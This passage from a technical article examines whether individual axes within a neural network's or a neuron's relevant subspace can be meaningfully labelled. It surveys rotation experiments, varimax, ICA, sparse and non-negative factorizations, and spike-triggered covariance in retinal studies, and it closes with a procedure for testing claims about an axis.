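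Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the whole layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation removed no information, since the next layer could undo it, just as a link function can compensate for rotated axes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, confirmed this by retraining the later layers, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

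Shi and colleagues note that a rotation can make individual neurons respond to several features while the features' directions stay at right angles to each other. This probably happened here, with the concepts still present in the layer but fewer of them lined up with a single coordinate.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one for BERT. AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit separately, which gives the layer a privileged basis. Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT's final output, where no such function acts on individual coordinates.

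The tests also differed. Bolukbasi's annotators could propose any name that fitted ten sentences, while Bau's team scored a fixed list of concepts over a whole data set. In the extended study, for example, the top images for one rotated axis consistently showed heads, so a person looking at them would probably have accepted "heads" as the label. Over all the images, though, the axis matched heads less well than an individual unit did.

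A fixed list of concepts has its own bias, because a rotated axis might follow a pattern that people would recognise but the list doesn't contain. That axis would not count as a match. This could explain part of the 80% drop, but probably not most of it, because the list covered more than a thousand concepts.

The training method also affects how well the units align with concepts. When the researchers added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations, the number of interpretable units fell considerably, although accuracy hardly changed (50.5%, compared with 50.0%). They suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

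Evidence from neuroscience also suggests that some axes are special. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) compared recordings from several brain systems with image and sound networks. They found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. This agreement would be hard to explain if each system's axes were rotated arbitrarily. Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes keep fewer neurons active and require less wiring to later areas.

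This evidence does not depend on anyone's labels, so the problems with top examples don't affect it. But it concerns the axes of individual neurons. A fitted axis usually mixes many neurons, and unless it lies close to a single neuron's axis, it resembles Bau's rotated axes more than the original units.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined how often the wording of interpretability papers is stronger than their methods justify. They rated the wording and the method behind each of 186 claims from 50 papers on a three-level scale: a correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. For example, if researchers only train a probe but write that a model "encodes" a concept, their wording is two levels above their method.

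The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of the claims, or 47.0% when the researchers excused common phrases such as "the circuit". Language models annotated the claims, and agreement among seven of them on the size of the gap was only moderate. The papers were also not a representative sample.

This pilot study measured overstatement in general and did not count labels on arbitrary axes. A paper that reported "adding the second axis makes the text more formal" would count as well worded if the researchers had tested that effect, even if another basis would have worked equally well. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing their figure as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

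Two of the common mistakes that Joshi and colleagues list are more directly relevant. In the first, a researcher finds that a feature matches a label on one set of examples and treats the label as a property of the feature itself. If the honest texts in those examples also tend to be formal, for instance, the researcher can't tell from them whether the feature represents honesty or formality. They recommend testing the label on several sets of examples in which such concepts vary separately, a test that BERT's neuron 221 would have failed.

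The second entry, "Subspace ≠ Coordinates", describes the rotation problem. A researcher shows that the projection onto a subspace predicts some behaviour, then assigns meanings to individual directions within the subspace, although every basis gives the same projection. Testing the labels on more examples doesn't solve this, because the labels of a rotated basis might pass the same tests.

According to Joshi and colleagues, labeling individual directions requires an additional assumption that selects a unique basis, such as sparsity or statistical independence. This assumption makes the axes reproducible but, as with the L1 penalty, does not guarantee that the network uses them.

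## Choosing axes by a stated rule

An analyst who wants individual axes can choose a numerical rule, score every basis of the fitted subspace with it, and report the best one. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same data gets the same axes, apart from their order and signs, unless several bases tie. Whether the axes mean anything depends on whether the rule's assumption is true of the system under study. Neuroscientists have often faced this problem, because they fit multi-index models to real neurons and can sometimes compare the axes with the neurons' actual inputs.

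### Sparse loadings and sparse scores

The entries of a direction are its loadings, and the projections of the inputs onto it are its scores. Varimax, a rule that psychologists have used since the 1950s, favours loadings that are either large or close to zero. If wⱼᵢ is entry i of axis j in d dimensions, varimax maximizes

Σⱼ [(1/d) Σᵢ wⱼᵢ⁴ − ((1/d) Σᵢ wⱼᵢ²)²],

which is the variance of the squared loadings, added up over the axes. For axes of length one, the second term is constant, so varimax simply maximizes the sum of the fourth powers.

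In the three-dimensional example, that sum is 1.54 for w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and 0.83 for v₁ and v₂. No rotation of w₁ and w₂ within the plane gives a higher sum. Like the L1 penalty, varimax assumes that the original coordinates are meaningful.

Varimax also assumes that each feature involves few coordinates. Suppose a network uses the average of four coordinates, along (½, ½, ½, ½), and a contrast between the first two and the last two, along (½, ½, −½, −½). The fourth powers of the entries sum to 0.5. Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), whose fourth powers sum to 1. Varimax would therefore return two groups of coordinates, and the analyst would miss both the average and the contrast.

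A sparsity rule can apply to the scores instead. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, do this for recordings of many neurons over time. Their method, sparse component analysis, minimizes the sum of the reconstruction error, a penalty on the absolute values of the scores, and a penalty on non-orthogonal loadings. It assumes that different computations are not always active at the same time.

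Suppose two computations each have a score of 1 when active and 0 otherwise. When only one is active, the absolute scores add up to 1 on the true axes and 1.41 on axes rotated by 45 degrees. When both are active, they add up to 2 on the true axes and 1.41 on the rotated axes, because the combined activity lies entirely along one rotated axis and the score on the other is zero.

If each computation lasts 100 milliseconds and they overlap for τ milliseconds, the total is 200 on the true axes and 1.41 × (200 − τ) on the rotated ones. The rotated axes give the smaller total once τ exceeds about 58.6 milliseconds, or 58.6% of each computation's duration, which matches the threshold of roughly 58% that Zimnik and colleagues report. Above that threshold, the sparsest axes represent what the two computations have in common and how they differ.

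Zimnik and colleagues consider this limitation acceptable. If two factors are nearly always active together, they may belong to one process, and only an experiment that separates them can show whether they do. Similarly, an analyst studying formality and positivity would need prompts in which each occurs without the other.

### Statistical independence

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses axes whose scores are as statistically independent as possible. The analyst first rescales the scores to be uncorrelated with variance 1, which leaves only a rotation to choose. One common version then looks for axes with large excess kurtosis, E[z⁴] − 3, in absolute value. If two independent scores have excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, an axis at angle θ from the first has

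κ(θ) = κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ.

If both scores follow a Laplace distribution, then κ₁ = κ₂ = 3, and the excess kurtosis is 3 along the true axes and 1.5 halfway between them. For Gaussian scores, it is zero at every angle.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so rotating standard Gaussian scores leaves their distribution unchanged. Another measure of independence would not help, because no criterion based on that distribution alone can detect the rotation.

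Projected activations could easily be close to Gaussian, since a sum of many small contributions tends to be. Elhage and colleagues found a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, the Gaussian value, in randomly rotated residual-stream coordinates. ICA software would still return axes for such data, because some angle always looks slightly less Gaussian than the rest by chance. In a sample of 1,000 Gaussian scores, the excess kurtosis typically differs from zero by about 0.15.

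ICA can also fail when the features are correlated, for example if the formal texts in a collection tend to be positive. It can find the sources of variation in the activations, but it ignores the response, so it provides no evidence about how later layers use those sources. If one network multiplied two projections and another added their squares, ICA would give the same axes for both, as long as the activations had the same distribution.

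### Non-negativity

Another rule requires every loading to be zero or positive, so that features can add up but not cancel. Two orthogonal axes can satisfy this rule only if they have no nonzero coordinate in common, because otherwise their dot product would be positive. Turning w₁ and w₂ by any angle between 0 and 90 degrees therefore produces a negative loading.

Without orthogonality, non-negativity constrains the axes much less. If w₁ and w₂ are non-negative, so are w₁ and w₁ + w₂, which span the same plane and fit equally well if the scores can take any value. The analyst then needs a further rule, usually a sparsity penalty.

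A non-negativity rule cannot recover a real feature that has loadings of both signs. In the four-coordinate example, the rule would exclude the contrast and, with orthogonal axes, return the same two groups as varimax.

### Spike-triggered covariance

Neuroscientists often study what a sensory neuron responds to by showing an animal or an isolated retina a randomly flickering pattern and recording when the neuron fires. They write each stretch of the stimulus as a vector s and model the probability of a spike as φ(k₁·s, …, k_M·s), where the directions k₁, …, k_M are called filters. This is a multi-index model with a 0/1 response.

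In *Spike-triggered covariance*, Samengo and Gollisch (2012) explain how to find the filters' subspace. Suppose the stimuli are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The experimenter collects the stimuli that came just before spikes and computes their covariance matrix. If a direction doesn't affect the neuron's response, the collected stimuli still have variance 1 along it, so its eigenvalue is 1. Eigenvalues clearly above or below 1 therefore indicate relevant directions.

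Their two-filter example shows why the eigenvectors need not be the filters. They simulated 5,000 spikes from a neuron with 20-dimensional stimuli and the spike probability

(1 − exp{−[(k₁·s)² + (k₂·s)²]/2.2²})⁴.

Two eigenvalues stood out and were roughly equal. Neither eigenvector matched a filter, but both filters lay in the plane that the eigenvectors spanned. The probability depends only on the sum of the two squared projections, so it has the same rotational symmetry as the squared-length response.

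Samengo and Gollisch then gave the same neuron stimuli that varied more along some directions than others. After they corrected for this uneven variation, the two eigenvalues were no longer equal. One eigenvector pointed in the direction within the plane along which the stimuli varied most, and the other was perpendicular to it. An experimenter would have seen two clearly ranked axes, but the ranking came from the stimuli, since the neuron had no preferred axes.

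In another of their examples, the eigenvectors did match the filters. The spike probability was a threshold function of k₁·s multiplied by a function of (k₂·s)². With orthogonal filters and Gaussian stimuli, such a product keeps the two projections independent among the stimuli that trigger spikes, so the covariance matrix is diagonal in the filter basis. But an experimenter can't tell from the eigenvectors alone which kind of neuron produced them.

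### The simplest link function

Real neurons often combine inputs from cells that respond to overlapping parts of the image, so their filters are not orthogonal. If two such filters have equal influence, swapping them leaves the neuron's response unchanged, so the eigenvectors are generally the filters' sum and difference. For filters 60 degrees apart, the sum is 30 degrees from each filter and the difference is 60 degrees from each.

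Kaardal, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Functional Bases for Multidimensional Neural Computations*, address this by choosing the axes on which the link function has a simple form. They first find the subspace with spike-triggered covariance. Then they search within it for directions F₁, …, F_n that make a chosen function predict the spikes as well as possible, and call the result a functional basis. They compared two functions:

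- OR: P(spike) = 1 − Πᵢ [1 − σ(Fᵢ·s − θᵢ)]
- AND: P(spike) = Πᵢ σ(Fᵢ·s − θᵢ)

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and θᵢ is a threshold. An OR neuron tends to fire when any projection exceeds its threshold, and an AND neuron tends to fire only when all of them do. The directions need not be orthogonal, so the search covers stretched and skewed bases as well as rotations.

In one simulation, the neuron responded if a small pattern appeared in any of the four corners of an image. The eigenvectors were mixtures of the four patterns. The OR fit recovered the patterns, and its predicted spike probabilities had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. The AND fit had a correlation of 0.77, and its four directions were nearly identical and matched none of the patterns.

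The number of directions also affects how well a fit recovers the features. For a neuron with eight features, an OR fit with seven directions recovered six of them and mixed the other two. A fit with nine recovered all eight and added a mostly redundant direction, whose threshold was so high that it rarely affected the predictions. The likelihood of the data stops rising at the correct number, so an analyst can use the likelihood to choose how many directions to fit.

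Kaardal and colleagues then analyzed recordings of 53 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, from a salamander retina exposed to about 38 minutes of flickering black and white squares. Thirty cells had more than one relevant dimension: 15 had two, nine had three and six had four. On held-out data, OR predicted the spikes better than AND in 28 of the 30 cells. Both functions did better than an unrestricted link function in every cell.

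The second comparison provides little evidence about the axes. An unrestricted link can approximate an OR function, so it probably did worse because it had too many values to estimate. For a cell with four dimensions, ten bins per axis give 10,000 bins, while the OR model has 20 parameters. The cell that Kaardal and colleagues examine most closely fired 8,389 spikes. *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction* (Williamson, Sahani and Pillow, 2015) shows that this problem can be serious even with one filter. In its simulation, a link function with 80 bins overestimated the information per spike by a factor of more than 1.5.

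The first comparison is more relevant, but the difference can be small. In the same cell, the OR model's log-likelihood was only about 0.5% better than the AND model's. The difference was many times its standard error, so it was unlikely to be noise, but with a slightly different list of candidate functions, a different model might have fit best and given different axes.

The shapes of the recovered features are stronger evidence. The first of this cell's four eigenvectors had a single sign, and each of the other three had two or more regions of opposite sign. The cell's four OR directions were all compact patches next to one another, each sensitive to dimming. Neither the OR function nor the fitting procedure uses the positions of the pixels, so the rule does not favour compact patches. Kaardal and colleagues suggest that the patches may be the receptive fields of bipolar cells, which pass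 signals to ganglion cells. But a ganglion cell should have around ten such inputs rather than four, so they also consider that the patches could be separate parts of the ganglion cell's own branches.

Not every neuron has a functional basis. Kaardal and colleagues note that a radially symmetric function, as in a standard model of some cells in the visual cortex, fits equally well in any basis. In real cells, small departures from symmetry might still help identify the inputs.

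A rule that chooses the axes on which the function is simplest can also select more than one set of axes. For example, the product x₁x₂ can be rewritten as the difference of squares (u² − v²)/2 on the rotated axes u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the two forms are equally simple.

### Checking the axes against the retina's wiring

Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017) tested their axes directly in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*. They approximated each stimulus that preceded a spike as a weighted sum of 20 non-negative spatial patterns, with weights that could have either sign. Some patterns were compact patches and others looked like noise. The researchers kept the patches as the cell's "subunits", the separate inputs that it combines nonlinearly.

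In a simulated cell with five overlapping subunits, 3,500 spikes were enough to recover all five. On recordings from salamander ganglion cells, spike-triggered covariance instead gave wave-like patterns across the whole receptive field.

Liu and colleagues then recorded from individual bipolar cells and the ganglion cells at the same time. For nine of 17 bipolar cells, the receptive field overlapped closely with a subunit, with a shared area above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and as high as 0.86. These matches are much better evidence for the axes than a plausible label, because the bipolar recordings were not used to choose them. The other eight cells are less informative, because a bipolar cell need not connect to the ganglion cells near it, so a missing match could mean either a wrong axis or no connection.

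The previous examples suggest that non-negativity alone would not have determined these patterns. In *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020) call the match with bipolar cells "an impressive validation", but point out that it relied on a sparsity setting that can change the size of the subunits. They also note that bipolar cells have suppressive surrounds, which non-negative patterns cannot represent.

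Their own method restricts the link function instead. It models the firing rate as g(Σₙ wₙ exp(Kₙ·s)), where each Kₙ is a subunit's filter, and sorts the stimuli that triggered spikes into overlapping clusters, one for each subunit. This is an additive model followed by an output function g, so the assumed form of g matters. For example, squaring exp(K₁·s) + exp(K₂·s) gives

exp(2K₁·s) + 2 exp((K₁ + K₂)·s) + exp(2K₂·s).

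A cell with two subunits and a squaring output is therefore identical to a cell with three subunits and no output function.

Shah and colleagues applied the method to OFF parasol ganglion cells in macaque retinas. Models with four to six subunits usually predicted held-out spikes best. The subunits were compact and covered the receptive field with little overlap, but they were larger and fewer than the bipolar cells that feed these ganglion cells. In a simulation with equally coarse stimuli, each recovered subunit combined several neighbouring bipolar cells, which probably explains the difference. Adding a subunit to the model typically split one existing subunit in two and hardly changed the rest. An axis from such a fit could represent a real group of inputs, but not a single bipolar cell.

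Shah and colleagues also designed stimuli that should produce no response in a cell with a single linear filter. Real cells responded, and a one-subunit model predicted almost none of the variation in their responses. Adding subunits improved the predictions, up to about four to six subunits. This is good evidence that the cells use several directions, but not that they use these particular axes.

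Refitting from different random starts was a more direct test. On simulated data, clustering gave consistent subunits, while non-negative factorization often mixed subunits together and gave results that changed with the start. The comparison left out the regularization and most of the random perturbations that Liu and colleagues use to avoid poor solutions, so their full method may work better than it did here.

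In a third approach, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018, *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*) fitted two-layer models to ganglion cells with about 40 minutes of data. These models predicted spikes 53% better than one-layer models, and their subunits also resembled bipolar cells. Methods with such different assumptions all find compact subunits, which is reassuring. Researchers who study language models rarely have a known component, like the bipolar cell, that an axis should match.

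### Constraints that recover single variables

Two theoretical papers from 2026 address which extra assumptions are enough to recover individual hidden variables, or latents, from a neural network's representation. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) consider a classifier whose labels depend on latents z through softmax(W\*z), where softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as the rank of W\*, the best possible network computes Az for some unknown matrix A, apart from components that don't affect its output. Each neuron is then a weighted sum of latents.

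Their first method for making each neuron encode a single latent uses non-negative activations and an energy constraint. They assume that the latents are non-negative and exponentially distributed within each class, and that there are exactly as many neurons as latents. Among the networks that classify best for a fixed overall variance of the activations, they choose the one with the smallest average squared activation. They prove that each of its neurons encodes exactly one latent, up to a positive scale.

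A simplified case shows why both constraints matter. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent latents with mean 1 and variance 1, and let a neuron compute az₁ + bz₂ with a² + b² = 1. Its variance is 1 and its average square is 1 + (a + b)². If a and b can't be negative, the average square is lowest, at 2, when one of them is zero. With equal weights it is 3. If negative weights were allowed, a = −b would lower it to 1, so the energy constraint alone would lead to a mixture.

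In simulations with ten random seeds, every type of network recovered the latents almost perfectly up to a linear transformation. Only networks with a ReLU output and sparse, non-negative latents moved towards recovering single latents, and only slowly. Zhou and Klindt prove that when the representation has too few dimensions, the best network is generally nonlinear in the latents, so even recovery up to a linear transformation fails.

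The second route uses sparsity and allows more latents than dimensions. It assumes that at most k latents are active at once, and that A maps no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero (the "spark condition"). If two latent vectors with at most k nonzero entries each gave the same activation, A would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it must be zero, and the two vectors must be the same.

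For example, suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) in a plane. If only one latent can be active, the activation (2, 2) must come from the third. If two can be active, it could also come from the first and second together, and the condition fails.

This argument shows that the latents are unique once we know A. Finding A from activations is a separate problem, which researchers usually approach with sparse autoencoders or other forms of dictionary learning. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data mostly missed the true directions, so a uniqueness theorem does not guarantee that a given training method will find them.

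Zheng and colleagues consider Gaussian latents, whose axes can't be identified from their distribution. They start from a network that represents the latents correctly up to a rotation. Their method, DSReg, then chooses the rotation that minimizes the number of nonzero entries in ∂x/∂z, the matrix of derivatives of the observed variables x with respect to the latents z. An entry counts as nonzero if the derivative is nonzero for a non-negligible share of inputs.

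Suppose one latent affects observed variables 1 and 2, and another affects 2 and 3. The matrix then has four nonzero entries. After a 45-degree rotation, each axis generally affects all three variables, so the matrix has six. Zheng and colleagues prove that minimizing the number of nonzero entries recovers the individual latents, up to order and sign, under two main conditions: no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables, which they call Structural Diversity, and the derivatives do not cancel when the latents are mixed.

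Both conditions are necessary in simple cases. If two latents affect the same variables, a rotation between them may leave the count unchanged. Even if they affect different sets of variables, cancellation can leave the count unchanged. For x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, the true latents give three nonzero entries. On the axes u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, x₁ depends only on u and x₂ depends on both, which also gives three, so the rule doesn't distinguish these axes from the true latents.

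Under the first condition, this rule can't help with an index model that has a single response, because every axis affects that response, so the sets are all identical. An analyst would need several responses that depend on different features.

### A procedure for claims about an axis

Before naming an axis, an analyst can take four steps:

1. **State the rule before looking at labels or top examples.** The statement should include the coordinates, any standardization, the number of axes and the candidate link functions, because each of these can change the result.
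2. **Compare the score with random rotations.** In the three-dimensional example, the varimax score of w₁ and w₂ is a third higher than the average over all rotations of the plane (1.54 compared with 1.15). In a random plane in 4,096 dimensions, the best rotation would typically be only about 1% above average. The chosen basis always beats random ones, because the analyst searched for the best, so the same search should also be run on random subspaces or on Gaussian scores with the same covariance.
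3. **Refit with new seeds and new data.** The analyst should match the axes one by one, since agreement between subspaces is not enough. New seeds on the same data test the search, and new samples test the effect of noise. A different collection of prompts tests whether the axes came from the choice of inputs, as they did in Samengo and Gollisch's second example.
4. **Report quantities that don't depend on the basis.** These include the projection matrix, the accuracy of an unrestricted link function on held-out data, and the effect of removing or swapping the whole subspace.

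An axis that passes the second and third steps is reproducible under the stated rule. If it fails either step, the analyst can still report the subspace and the results from the fourth step. To argue that the network uses a reproducible axis, the analyst needs evidence that does not follow from the rule itself, such as Liu and colleagues' bipolar recordings. They also measured how much overlap could arise by chance, by randomly rotating the ganglion cells' receptive fields on the retina and shuffling their positions.
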